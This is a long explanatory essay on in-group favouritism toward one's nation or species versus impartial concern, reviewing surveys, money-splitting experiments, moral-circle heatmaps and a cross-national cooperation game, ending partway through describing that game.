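# Favouring one's own nation or species over impartial concern for all intelligent beings

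## What it means to favour one's own nation or species

Many people care more about their compatriots than about foreigners, and most care more about humans than about any other kind of being. Psychologists call this in-group favouritism, which means giving members of one's own group more help, trust or moral weight than others because they belong to it. Moral philosophers contrast it with impartial concern, which gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them.

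Asking people to divide a small sum of money can reveal a preference for their own nation. In *Moral Universalism*, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021) asked a representative sample of about 6,600 Americans to split a hypothetical $100 between a random person living in the United States and a random person from anywhere in the world. Respondents could keep none of the money, and had to assume that both people were equally rich and that neither would find out who had sent it. These conditions remove the obvious practical reasons for an uneven split, such as that the foreigner is probably poorer or that the compatriot might return the favour. A respondent who gives $70 to the American is, as far as one can tell from a survey, favouring Americans as such.

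The equivalent choice between species requires an invented being, because no known animal has the mind of a human adult. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) invented an extraterrestrial species, the Atlans, in *Humans first*. A human and an Atlan with equally advanced minds both need urgent help, but a rescuer can help only one. Slightly more than half of the American participants thought a human rescuer should save the human, and nearly all the others wanted a coin flip.

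### The nested groups

Every person belongs to several nested groups. A Finn, for example, is also a human and a member of some wider set of beings that can feel or think. A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests they count for those beings' own sake, and it need not match any of these groups. Someone may love a dog but care nothing for people in a neighbouring country. Few people would now argue on principle that foreigners, racial minorities, women or disabled people lack full moral status, but according to *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people routinely denied them full status, or any status at all, for much of history.

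The widest group is sometimes described as all sentient beings and sometimes as all intelligent beings, but these are different groups. A sentient being can feel pleasure or pain, while an intelligent being, in the sense that matters to this debate, can reason, plan ahead and usually also tell right from wrong. A mouse is sentient but not intelligent in this sense, and a machine that reasoned and planned but felt nothing would be intelligent but not sentient. Babies feel pain but cannot yet reason, and people with severe cognitive impairments may also fall outside this definition of intelligence. Humanity therefore does not fit entirely within the group of intelligent beings, unless a whole species is classed by what its typical adults can do.

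Philosophers have based theories of moral status on both reasoning and feeling. Kant tied dignity to autonomy, the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning. Peter Singer, the utilitarian best known for his defence of animals, gives equal consideration to the interests of every being that can feel. Neither theory matches the common belief that all babies have the same full status as adults while most animals have less, because a test of reason excludes babies and a test of feeling includes most animals. The choice of test also affects how many beings other than humans would receive equal concern. Including all sentient beings would immediately add billions of farmed animals, while including all intelligent beings would add at most a few species of ape or dolphin, plus any machines or extraterrestrials that qualified.

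### Four meanings of "putting one's own first"

People who put their own country first can mean at least four things by it. Some identify with their country, saying "we" about its football team and feeling shame at its crimes. Some give compatriots more moral weight, so that a compatriot's broken leg matters more than a foreigner's. Some recognise a special duty to compatriots, which is a duty based on their relationship and is compatible with everyone having equal worth. And some deny that outsiders count at all. People can take any of these four attitudes towards humanity as well.

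A person can believe she has special duties to her compatriots without feeling attached to her nation or thinking its people matter more. For example, a Finnish tax inspector might care nothing for the flag and think a Peruvian pensioner's hunger is exactly as bad as a Finnish pensioner's. She might still believe she owes Finnish pensioners something she does not owe Peruvians, because they paid for the schools she went to. She would also think that a tax inspector in Lima owes the same to the pensioners there.

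Having a special duty to one's own group is different from believing that its members' interests count for more. A reason is agent-neutral if anyone able to act on it would share it, and agent-relative if one person may have it and another not. *Special Obligations* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Peter, who could buy Mary a dinner that she would enjoy. Her enjoyment gives Paul as much reason to buy it as Peter. If Peter is her friend, though, he has a further reason that Paul lacks, even if he doesn't think Mary is worthier or needier than other people. One way to tell special duties from greater weight is therefore to ask what an outsider ought to do. If Finns counted for more, Peruvians too would have reason to rescue Finns first, whereas special duties would give each rescuer reason to put their own compatriots first. The test is imperfect, because a person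 can also give her own group's interests more weight without expecting outsiders to do the same, and her choices will then look just like those of someone with a special duty.

The inspector's position has serious defenders. David Miller's *Reasonable Partiality Towards Compatriots* combines special duties to compatriots with duties of global justice. Similarly, Qi argues in *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism* that shared humanity gives us special obligations to one another but does not entitle us to always count human interests above comparable interests of animals. The four attitudes are not wholly independent, however. Denying that outsiders count means giving them a weight of zero, which is incompatible with weighing everyone equally.

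Some evidence suggests that these attitudes are also only weakly related in real people. Bai, Gauri and Fiske (2021), in *Cosmopolitan morality trades off in-group for the world, separating benefits and protection*, surveyed people in eight countries about moral cosmopolitanism, which means giving all humanity at least as much priority as one's compatriots when their interests conflict. One item asked whether citizens should accept a lower standard of living if that made the world more equal. Identifying with the world as a whole correlated only weakly with moral cosmopolitanism (below 0.3, after controls), and so did having a moral circle that includes foreigners. This makes sense, since someone can feel kinship with all humanity, or believe that every person matters morally, and still be unwilling to accept a lower standard of living to make the world more equal.

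Economists use "universalism" to mean treating strangers the same as members of one's own group. It describes how evenly people spread their generosity, not how generous they are, so someone who would give a penny to a cousin and a penny to a stranger is fully universalist. National parochialism is a pattern of behaviour in which people cooperate more with members of their own nation than with others. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, this pattern was associated with a wish to favour insiders rather than to disadvantage outsiders. That finding fits giving insiders extra weight, or having a special duty to them, better than it fits excluding outsiders from concern, but it doesn't show which of the first two explains the pattern.

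### Moral weight, with numbers

Moral weight is how much a unit of one being's interest counts against the same unit of another's. Suppose that a human and a hen each spend an hour in pain, and that the hen's pain is 0.4 times as intense (an invented figure). If pain counts equally whoever feels it, the hen's hour counts for 0.4 of the human's, and two and a half hours of hen pain matter as much as one hour of human pain. This is still impartial, since the hen's hour counts for less only because the pain is less intense. Now suppose that a farmer favours humans by multiplying the result by 0.1 because the sufferer is a hen. Her hour then counts for 0.04 of the human's, and 25 hours of her pain matter as much as one hour of human pain. The 0.1 is the moral weight he gives the hen, and the 25 is his exchange rate, the number of units of one outcome that a chooser treats as equal to one unit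 of another.

A moral weight cannot be inferred from an exchange rate alone. The farmer's neighbour might weigh all pain equally but believe that hens feel it at only 4% of human intensity, and she would also arrive at 25. Similarly, many philosophers who reject any difference in status would still save a human before a rabbit, because they think the human loses more by dying. This kind of explanation is harder to give between nations, since Finns and Peruvians feel pain alike. Someone who values one life at home as much as five abroad can hardly explain it by how much each person loses, though he might appeal to a special duty.

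The phrase "moral weight" also has a second use, which invites confusion. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, equates an animal's moral weight, under stated assumptions, with its capacity for welfare. It defines that capacity as the gap between the best and worst states the animal can be in at one time, multiplied by its lifespan. In this sense, the intensity of the hen's pain (the 0.4) bears on her moral weight, but the farmer's 0.1 does not. Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, grants that the assumptions linking capacity for welfare to moral weight are controversial, and describes estimates of that capacity as something more modest than moral weights.

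### Speciesism and its neighbours

Moral anthropocentrism is the view that humans should have priority over other beings, for whatever reason. Someone who carries a stranger out of a burning house and leaves the cat behind probably holds this view. If their reason is that humans can plan, reason and form deep relationships, they have no ground for preferring a human to a non-human with the same abilities, and should flip a coin to decide which one to save.

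Speciesism is giving beings different moral weight merely because of their species. Suppose there were another species, the Atlans, who were typically as intelligent as humans. A speciesist who favours humans would save a human from a fire rather than an equally gifted Atlan. A similar view holds that an individual's moral status depends on what is typical of its species, so a human with a severe cognitive impairment ranks above a chimpanzee with the same abilities. People who hold this view must also rank a similarly impaired Atlan above the chimpanzee, because typical Atlans are as intelligent as typical humans, but a speciesist need not.

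The word "speciesism" dates from the 1970s and was popularised by Singer. *The Moral Status of Animals* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which he compares speciesists to racists, who give greater weight to the interests of their own race when interests clash. Many writers therefore treat the word as an accusation. *What Is Speciesism?* (Horta, 2010) defines it as the unjustified disadvantageous treatment or consideration of those outside a given species. Under this definition, it makes no sense to ask whether speciesism is justified, and psychologists would have to settle the ethics before measuring it. A descriptive definition avoids both problems because it leaves open whether the treatment is justified.

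Caviola and colleagues distinguish two forms of speciesism. Species-relativism is the view that members of every species should put their own species first. Species-absolutism is the view that humans are worth more, so even non-humans should put humans first. Suppose an Atlan, a non-human being, finds a human and another Atlan drowning, and the two are equally intelligent. The Atlan should save the other Atlan according to relativism, but the human according to absolutism. On both views, a human rescuer should save the human. McMahan's *Our Fellow Creatures* describes a view similar to absolutism, on which belonging to the human species itself confers a status that gives reasons to all moral agents. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams considers what could make humanity matter absolutely. His clearest case is a universe whose God has a special concern for humans.

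Relativism does not fit neatly under speciesism because it rests on special duties, which do not require that anyone's interests weigh less. Caviola and colleagues can include it because they use "value" broadly, for any kind of priority, including a stronger duty to aid. The difference affects who has a reason to spare humans. If humans must spare human babies only because they belong to the same species, a visiting Martian has no such reason to spare them, but most people think that he does.

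Favouring one's own nation over the rest of humanity is like favouring humanity over other intelligent beings. In both cases, a person belongs to a smaller group within a larger one and puts the smaller group first. In *The ethics of killing*, McMahan suggests that partiality for our own species may dull our sensitivity to other sentient beings, and he finds something analogous in nationalism.

### What each kind of evidence can show

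Surveys show what people are prepared to state and how opinion divides, but the answers have no consequences for respondents. Enke and colleagues tested whether this matters by comparing hypothetical splits of money with identical splits of real money over a week. After they allowed for measurement error, the correlation was about 0.50, as high as the correlation between two rounds with real money. Hypothetical questions therefore rank people about as well as questions with real money. However, a correlation cannot rule out that everybody claims to be somewhat fairer than they are.

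Experiments with real stakes show what people do, but one act can have several causes. A player in a cooperation game may help a compatriot because he cares about her or because he expects compatriots to help him in return. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* therefore separates trust from favouritism, and also lists avoidance, permission to harm and in-group bias. Withholding help is also different from attacking, and *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* challenges the inference that people who cooperate less with outsiders must also compete harder with them.

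Rescue dilemmas have no real stakes, but they let researchers control what varies. Real humans differ from real animals in dozens of ways at once, and in real life the chooser is always human. Only an invented case can hold intelligence fixed or give the decision to a non-human, though some participants may struggle to imagine such a case.

Studies of children can show how early a preference appears and whether it grows or shrinks with age, which is evidence of how much of it people learn. Evolutionary models show that favouritism could spread under certain assumptions about how groups meet, compete and reproduce. They do not establish whether those assumptions held for our ancestors, or whether we should approve of favouritism.

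Only philosophical argument addresses that last question directly, but psychology can bear on it. Caviola and colleagues point out that the case for putting humans first may weaken if the preference turns out to rest on something philosophers regard as morally irrelevant. Someone who defends the preference by citing human reason needs to explain why people still prefer humans to other beings that reason equally well, if they do.

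The newest tests for this kind of favouritism examine AI systems. Researchers can give a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own) many pairs of outcomes to choose between, then calculate how much of one outcome it would trade for another. Such tests can show whether the model consistently favours one nation or species, even when the questions are reworded. Favouritism in the output does not establish that the model cares about anyone, but it could matter a good deal to the people it disadvantages.

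## What people say in surveys about nation, humanity and animals

Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, asked about 12,000 adults in eleven rich countries, "Which group of people do you advocate for when you vote?" Fellow citizens were the most common answer, at 32%. But 45% chose a group wider than the nation, with 22% choosing humans and 23% choosing sentient beings, explained in the questionnaire as humans and animals. A further 17% said they voted for themselves and their family, and 6% for a community such as their region or gender.

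Half of the Europeans chose one of the two widest groups, but only 30% of the Japanese did. The figure for Saudi Arabia was 57%, but Fabre worded the question differently there and in Russia, asking which group people would mainly help if they were the richest person on Earth. People can more easily be generous to humanity with an imaginary fortune than with their only vote, so the Saudi figure doesn't show that Saudis put their nation first less often than Europeans do. Answers also differed widely by political leaning, with 59% of people who leaned left choosing humans or sentient beings, against 32% of those on the centre-right or far right.

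Choosing "humans" commits a voter to very little. Fellow citizens are humans too, and a German who thinks that good German government benefits everybody could choose "humans" without giving up anything for a foreigner. The answer therefore doesn't show how voters would weigh a compatriot's interests against a foreigner's. Fabre also asked this question near the end, after respondents had considered many proposals for helping poor countries, which may have put some of them in a universalist mood.

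At the start of the survey, before respondents could guess its topic, global poverty hardly came up. Fabre asked each person an open question about their concerns, their wishes, a neglected issue or the greatest injustice of all. Money and the cost of living appeared in 31% of the answers about concerns and wishes, while almost nobody wished for global redistribution. Even among the answers about injustice, only about 3% clearly referred to inequality between countries or to hunger and poverty in poor ones. Respondents also divided the revenue of a hypothetical global wealth tax among five kinds of spending, and 87% gave something to public services in low-income countries. The average share for these services was 17.5%, slightly less than the 20% of an equal split, although 45% of the sample said they vote for humans or sentient beings.

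Even so, the 45% may have been sincere. People who chose the wider groups were more likely to support global redistribution (a correlation of 0.37), and their choice predicted their views on such policies better than their income, country or party did. Some respondents may still have said what made them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. A list experiment can detect this bias. Half the participants see a list of policies, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. Everybody reports only how many they support, so nobody has to reveal which. In an earlier study, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch used this method in the United States and four European countries and found no such bias in support for a global climate scheme that would cost those countries money. That is reassuring about one policy, but they did not test the question about voting this way.

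Government policy is far less generous than these answers. Fabre cites a calculation by Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2005) that the American aid budget makes sense only if the government values an American's welfare 2,000 times as much as a foreigner's. Allowing for aid that officials waste or divert would lower the ratio. Fabre takes the gap between policy and survey answers as evidence that governments don't reflect their citizens' views. He also considers the less flattering explanation that citizens accept global redistribution when asked but rarely care enough to demand it.

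### Sharing benefits and preventing harm

Bai and colleagues built a scale around the conflict between nation and world, which the question about voting does not cover. They asked 5,772 people in the United States, Guatemala, Colombia, Spain, the United Kingdom, Germany, China and Japan how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Five statements concern sharing benefits. One is that citizens must accept a lower standard of living if this "substantially contributes to global justice". The other four concern preventing harm. One of these is that terrorist attacks in other countries are as bad as "when they happen in our nation".

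People scored much higher on the statements about preventing harm than on those about sharing benefits. The average for sharing benefits was 3.39, and 46% of people scored above the midpoint of 3.5. For preventing harm, the average was 5.27, and 95% scored above the midpoint. Americans were the least willing to share benefits (2.93) and Spaniards the most (4.01). The Japanese had the lowest average on preventing harm (4.55), but it was still higher than any country's average on sharing benefits.

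Bai and colleagues explain the difference by noting that people can favour their own group without wanting to hurt anybody else. On this account, most people accept a duty not to harm foreigners, but about half do not accept a duty to share with them. This is plausible, but the statements also differ in how much sacrifice they involve. Three of the five on benefits involve citizens accepting a lower standard of living, while none of the four on harm involves giving anything up. Those four are only about whether two events are equally bad, or a joke equally inappropriate. A Finn could think a bomb in Lima exactly as bad as a bomb in Helsinki and still want Finland to spend its police budget in Helsinki.

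The 95% therefore comes closer to measuring moral weight, while the 46% also reflects how much people are willing to sacrifice. The Finnish tax inspector, who thinks a Peruvian's hunger is as bad as a Finn's but also thinks she owes more to Finns, could score high on harm and low on benefits without contradicting herself. A selfish man who would refuse a lower standard of living even to help poorer compatriots would also score low on benefits, although he doesn't favour his nation. So the 54% who scored below the midpoint do not all put their compatriots first.

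The researchers also let each participant divide $1 of real money between Teach for All, an international education charity, and its national counterpart, such as Teach for America. Half of the participants could also keep the money. Each extra point on the benefit scale was associated with giving about 4 percentage points more to the international charity, and each extra point on the harm scale with about 1 more. People at opposite ends of the benefit scale would differ by roughly 20 points on average, but most of the variation in donations remains unexplained.

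Bai and colleagues then tried to change how people gave. They had 1,162 Americans read statements by earlier participants, either about the need for education throughout the world or about helping Americans first. The readers wrote down pros and cons of each statement or told a personal story about it, and then divided $1 among six charities. Those who read the global statements gave 50% to international charities, compared with 38% for those who read the patriotic ones. In earlier studies with a slightly different choice of charities, Americans had given about 36% without reading anything, so the difference probably arose mostly because the global statements increased international giving.

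The researchers describe this as making concepts such as "world" and "both" easier to bring to mind. However, some of the global statements also contained arguments, for instance that the educational problem is much larger abroad than in America, and participants may have found these convincing. Either way, a few minutes of reading and writing moved the average donation from a clear national preference to an even split, at least during the study. When the stake is a dollar, many people's preference for compatriots does not seem very firm.

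### Identifying with humanity

International surveys often ask how close people feel to their country and to the world. The Identification With All Humanity scale does this in more detail, with nine questions about each of three groups: people in one's community, people in one's country and all humans everywhere. One question asks how much respondents identify with each group, meaning how much they feel part of it, love it and have concern for it. Answers run from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and a person can answer 5 every time.

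*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) used this scale with about 14,000 visitors to a research website. More conservative visitors identified more with their country (r = 0.28), and more liberal visitors identified more with all humanity (r = 0.34). The sample had five times as many liberals as conservatives, but a supplementary analysis of nationally representative American data from the World Values Survey (1994 to 2014) found differences in the same direction.

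Neither result shows what people would give up. Bai and colleagues found only a weak link between identifying with the world and scores on their own scale (a correlation of 0.25 with each half), so identification accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people in their willingness to share with the world. A government that knew its citizens felt very close to humanity would still know little about whether they would vote for more foreign aid.

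### The moral-circle heatmap

The idea of a moral circle that widens in stages is much older than the surveys. Graham and colleagues (2017) quote the historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote in 1869 that benevolence at first embraces only the family, then expands to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. In one study, Waytz and colleagues drew this idea as a diagram of 16 rings. Immediate family is at the centre, everyone in one's country is in ring 7, everyone on all continents is in ring 9 and all mammals are in ring 10. The outermost rings are for all living things, including plants, then all natural things, including rocks, and finally everything in existence.

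The study's 131 American participants did two tasks with these 16 categories. In one, they divided 100 "moral units", representing their concern, among the categories. In the other, they clicked on the ring that marked the extent of their moral circle. The blog post *moral circles* (2024) reproduces the instructions for the clicking task, which state that a ring includes all the rings inside it. A participant who clicked on mammals was therefore also including her family, her friends and every other human.

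The clicks produced two heatmaps, one for liberals and one for conservatives, with the brightest colours where most people had clicked. The liberals clicked further out, among animals and other living things, and the conservatives clicked closer to the centre. The heatmaps later spread on social media as evidence that liberals care more about animals, or even rocks, than about their own families. Right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security used them this way, according to *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026). The heatmaps suited an existing dispute about how widely people should care. Marshall and colleagues (2025) describe a reaction against calls for a wider moral circle, in which critics want people to cultivate an ordered, narrower kind of care instead.

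This reading is wrong because the heatmaps show how far people's concern extends, not what they care about most. Every click includes the innermost ring, so the heatmaps contain no information about how much anybody cares about their family. The paper's caption encourages the mistake by saying the heatmaps show "highest moral allocation", while the main text correctly says that participants clicked on the extent of their circle.

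The task with 100 units does measure who gets more, and in it the more conservative participants gave a larger share to humans (a correlation of 0.32). But Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism* objects that the fixed budget itself creates the conflict between recipients. A father who gives a unit to his cousin has one fewer to give to his child, yet nobody would conclude that kindness to cousins wrongs children. Waytz and colleagues had seen the problem and repeated the task with 263 people who could give out as many units as they liked. Their totals ranged from 10 to 10<sup>53</sup>. Conservatives still gave a larger share to humans, but the correlation fell to 0.14, and liberals and conservatives did not differ in the total they gave.

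The objection holds for kindness, which a person can often extend to one more cousin without taking anything from anyone else. It is less convincing for money, rescue workers or vaccines, which are limited. A fixed budget is a poor measure of how much people care but a reasonable one of how they would set priorities under scarcity.

Law, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, tested the popular reading of the heatmap with both kinds of task. Liane Young worked on both this paper and the 2019 one. The researchers used the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which lists targets such as relatives, people of other religions, animals, plants and villains. Participants rate each target separately, from 0 (outside their moral boundary) to 3 (in their inner circle). Unlike the rings, the scale lets people include whales and exclude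 foreigners, or rate animals above relatives.

Almost no political group showed such a reversal. The researchers analysed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, four online samples with 3,201 people in total and a new sample of 899. In the online samples, liberals, moderates and conservatives all gave their highest ratings to the people closest to them. Liberals rated more distant targets higher than conservatives did, but they did not rate family and friends lower. The only exception was in the representative sample, where the most conservative participants did not clearly distinguish between relatives and outsiders, because they rated their relatives slightly lower than other participants did. This result did not recur in the new sample, and Law told Dolan that he regards it as a lead for future research.

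*Dispelling the Myth of Moral Inversion*, a preprint covering the first two sets of data, also reports that people who cared more about distant others tended to care more about close ones. Some of this may come from how people use rating scales, since someone who tends to give high ratings will give them to family and strangers alike. The ratings also have a ceiling, so a mother who gives both her son and a foreign stranger the top rating of 3 cannot show that she would save her son first.

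The fixed budget removes this ceiling. When the 899 participants of the new sample divided 100 points among several categories, liberals gave more than conservatives to plants and future generations. They gave slightly less to family and friends, so the popular reading contains a small truth. But family and friends still received the most points from every political group. Law describes the political differences in concern for distant targets as modest, often explaining only 1% to 3% of the variation between people, and the preference for close others as very large.

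These results are strong evidence that wide concern need not replace love of one's family. They are weaker evidence about nations, because most compatriots are strangers. Someone can care far more about her sister than about anyone else and have no preference between a stranger in her own country and one abroad.

### Counting animals in public decisions

The 23% of Fabre's respondents who said they vote for sentient beings had to pick a single group. Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, instead asked 1,526 French adults, a sample representative by age and gender, how much weight animals should get. Their question compares reducing suffering in an animal, such as a cow, with reducing an equal amount of suffering in a human. It comes from a Swedish survey of 1,072 people that Johansson-Stenman published in 2018, so the two countries' answers can be compared.

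| Weight of animal suffering in public decisions | France | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Only as far as it makes humans suffer | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Much less than human suffering | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| Somewhat less than human suffering | 17.6% | 30.3% |
| Equal to human suffering | 41.6% | 49.3% |
| More than human suffering | 21.6% | 3.2% |

In France, 93% of respondents wanted animal suffering to count directly, whether or not any human minded, and 63% wanted it to count at least as much as human suffering. Taken literally, these answers mean that most French people reject speciesism. In addition, 88% wanted society to give the same weight to equal suffering in a cow and a chicken.

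The condition of equal suffering explains part of this, because it removes the most common reason for putting humans first, that humans suffer more or have more to lose. A respondent could choose "equal" and still put almost any human problem before any cow's, like the farmer's neighbour who weighs all pain equally but thinks that hens barely feel it. Psychologists more often measure such attitudes with the Speciesism Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with general statements about the standing and treatment of animals.

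The finding that 21.6% gave animals more weight than humans is harder to believe. Espinosa and Treich call the figure implausible, and it is almost seven times the Swedish one. They suggest that some respondents chose the most extreme answer to express strong concern for animals. Others may have missed the word "equal" and answered that animals currently suffer more than humans. Social desirability may also have influenced answers, and Espinosa and Treich recommend a list experiment to measure it. They think it less likely that people were trying to please the researchers, because this was the first question in the survey and gave little hint of what the researchers hoped to find.

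If misreading or exaggeration affected the top answer, it probably affected the "equal" answer too, so 63% is best treated as an upper estimate. The whole pattern is still hard to dismiss, because just over half of the Swedish respondents wanted equal or greater weight for animals, even though very few chose the extreme option.

People's diets partly match their answers. Espinosa and Treich ran 97,200 versions of their analysis, varying the statistical model, the control variables and the rules for excluding participants. In 89% of them, people who ate more animal products gave significantly less weight to animal suffering. Yet humans kill about 80 billion land animals for food every year and rear most farmed animals intensively, so many people who want a cow's pain to count as much as their own must also buy products that involve such pain.

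## How people divide money and cooperate across borders

Dividing a fixed sum forces people to choose between a compatriot and a foreigner, which a question about voting does not. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) put this choice to 63,788 people in 60 countries through the Gallup World Poll, which interviews nationally representative samples, mostly by telephone. Interviewers asked people to imagine that they had earned $1,000 and had to divide all of it between a random stranger from their own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world, both with the same living standard. The researchers converted the sum into local currency and scaled it to national income.

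In the average country, people gave the foreigner 37.5% of the money, or $375, and the compatriot $625. Respondents also divided money between a stranger in their own country and someone closer to them, such as a relative, a friend, a neighbour or a person of the same religion or ethnic background. They gave the stranger 38.1% on average. People therefore favoured an unknown compatriot over an unknown foreigner about as much as they favoured these closer groups, on average, over an unknown compatriot.

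Across all the questions, 26% of respondents always divided the money equally, while 17% gave the more distant person a fifth or less. Countries' average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia, but a person's country accounted for only about 8% of the variation between individuals. Some of the remaining variation must be measurement error, but people in the same country can clearly differ a great deal.

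Most people who favoured their own group seem to have thought it right to do so. The interviewers asked half of the sample how they would divide the money if they did what they believed was morally right. This lowered the average share for the closer person by only 0.6 percentage points, from about 63%. Some of these respondents also had to assume that both recipients were equally good people, which made no clear difference. Few people, therefore, probably gave compatriots more because they thought them more deserving.

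In 11% of decisions, people gave more to the more distant person, and Cappelen and colleagues suspected that many of these answers were the wrong way round. Among most respondents, those who gave distant people more were also more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month, but this relationship reversed among those who gave distant people more than half. The researchers therefore flipped the answers of 6.8% of respondents. The raw data lead to very similar results, with one exception concerning democracy.

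### From a split to a moral weight

How a giver splits money between a compatriot and a foreigner can show how much moral weight the giver attaches to each, if we assume how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a recipient gets more. Suppose the giver wants to do as much good as possible, but counts a benefit to the compatriot *w* times as much as an equal benefit to the foreigner. Cappelen and colleagues assume logarithmic utility, which means one more dollar is worth 1/*x* to someone who has received *x* dollars.

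Suppose a giver hands $600 to the compatriot and $400 to the foreigner. If she likes this split best, moving a dollar in either direction cannot improve it, so the last dollar must be worth as much in the compatriot's hands (*w*/600) as in the foreigner's (1/400). This gives *w* = 600/400 = 1.5, so she counts the compatriot's benefit one and a half times as much as the foreigner's. By the same formula, the average split of $625 and $375 implies a weight of 1.67. Few people may hold that weight, because half of all decisions in the survey were equal splits and 15% gave everything to the closer person.

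The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value (the curvature of utility). Economists often assume that one more dollar on top of *x* dollars is worth 1/*x*<sup>γ</sup>, where a higher γ means a faster loss. The implied weight is the ratio of the two amounts raised to the power γ, and logarithmic utility is the case where γ = 1. The figures in this table are illustrative and do not come from the survey.

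| Compatriot / foreigner | Weight if γ = 0.5 | Weight if γ = 1 | Weight if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 / $500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $600 / $400 | 1.22 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| $625 / $375 | 1.29 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| $800 / $200 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

If γ were 0, every dollar would be worth the same, and a giver who even slightly preferred the compatriot would give him everything.

The formula also treats the gift as the only money the recipients have. If each already had $10,000, and logarithmic utility applied to the total, a split of $600 and $400 would imply a weight of only 10,600/10,400, or 1.02, and a weight of 1.1 would give the compatriot the whole sum. So the same $600 could reflect a very slight preference or a strong one. The splits are useful for comparing people, but the weights derived from them are only as accurate as the assumptions about utility.

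Fabre cites a weight of 2,000 for the American aid budget. Under the simple logarithmic formula, a giver with that weight would leave the foreigner 50 cents out of $1,000.

Even a precise weight could reflect a special duty rather than greater concern. Cappelen and colleagues mention a duty that compatriots owe one another because they cooperate under the same institutions, an idea they trace to the philosopher John Rawls.

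### Prices, wealth and social standing

Some people who weigh everyone equally may still give compatriots more for economic reasons. In *How to properly measure moral universalism*, Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026) make this objection mainly to Enke and colleagues' earlier American version of the task, which told respondents to assume that both people had the same income. $50 buys far more in Ethiopia than in the United States, so a respondent who wants both people to receive the same amount of goods must give the American more dollars. Two people with the same income can also differ in savings and property. And $20,000 a year is a low income in the United States but a very high one in Uganda, so a respondent who cares about social standing may regard the American as needier.

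The global survey specified the same living standard instead of the same income, which deals with much of this problem. But the gift itself still buys more in some countries than in others. If a dollar bought twice as much abroad, a respondent who wanted to give both people the same amount of goods would send $667 to the compatriot and $333 to the foreigner, which is more uneven than the average split in the survey.

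But an impartial giver who wanted the money to do the most good, and who assumed logarithmic utility, would still send $500 to each. Each dollar would buy the foreigner twice as much, but he would already have twice as many goods, so he would value each additional good half as much.

The survey allows a rough test of the objection. Prices tend to be lower in poor countries, so people who care about equal goods should give more to compatriots if they live in a rich country and more to foreigners if they live in a poor one. But the share that people gave to the foreigner was unrelated to their country's income per head (a correlation of -0.01). Rich and poor countries differ in many other ways that could hide the effect, but it's hard to believe that prices explain most of the preference for compatriots.

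Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne would tell respondents that the gift has the same real purchasing power everywhere and that both people have a similar social standing in their own countries, though they accept that this might not change the results. The improvement seems easy to make. They also worry that respondents picture only foreigners whose lives resemble their own. This is harder to fix, because any instruction to imagine two equally well-off people encourages respondents to do that.

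### Age, politics, kinship and democracy

Older people divided the money less evenly in almost every country. Cappelen and colleagues estimate that an 80-year-old gives the more distant person 4.7 percentage points less than a 20-year-old does. Men gave that person about 2 points less than women did. Graduates were more universalist in rich Western countries but less so in poor and middle-income ones, so researchers who studied only the West could wrongly conclude that education makes people more universalist everywhere.

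People who gave the foreigner a larger share were more likely to want their government to help the poor abroad as well as at home. Giving him half rather than nothing was associated with a rise of 0.17 on a four-point scale of agreement, after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. Universalism was linked to left-wing views mostly in rich countries, and the links were about twice as strong in rich Western countries as in other rich countries such as Japan and South Korea.

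Countries with a history of tight kinship, where people lived and worked within large extended families, were less universalist. The correlation was -0.42 after adjusting for national income, but without that adjustment it was only -0.18 and could be due to chance. One explanation for the link is that people benefit more from favouring relatives when they mostly work and trade with them. The correlation uses the combined measure of universalism, which includes questions about family and friends, so it is weak evidence about favouring one's own nation in particular.

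Democratic countries were more universalist on the combined measure, but countries differ in many other ways, so this alone cannot show that democracy is the cause. Cappelen and colleagues therefore compared age groups within countries. In a country that recently became democratic, the young have spent a larger share of their lives under democracy than the old. In a country that recently stopped being democratic, the reverse is true. People with more experience of democracy divided money slightly more evenly than would be expected from their age and country.

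This evidence is weak, though, for the choice between a compatriot and a foreigner. The estimate was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for income, education and other characteristics. Migrants from more democratic countries did not give foreigners a clearly larger share than other migrants in the same country did. The overall result for age groups disappeared when the researchers used the raw answers instead of the corrected ones. Living in a democracy may make people fairer to their fellow citizens without making them fairer to foreigners.

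### A cooperation game in 42 nations

In the money task, respondents give nothing up. In a prisoner's dilemma, they can help somebody else only at their own expense. The experiment in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* gave each of 18,411 participants ten units, each worth two and a half minutes of the average wage in their country. They could keep the units or send any number of them to a partner, who would receive double. The partner had the same choice. These are the outcomes if each player sends everything or nothing:

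| | Partner sends 10 | Partner sends 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player sends 10** | Both end with 20 | Player 0, partner 30 |
| **Player sends 0** | Player 30, partner 0 | Both end with 10 |

Both players do better if both send everything than if both send nothing. But each player loses every unit she sends, whatever her partner does, so a purely selfish player would send nothing.

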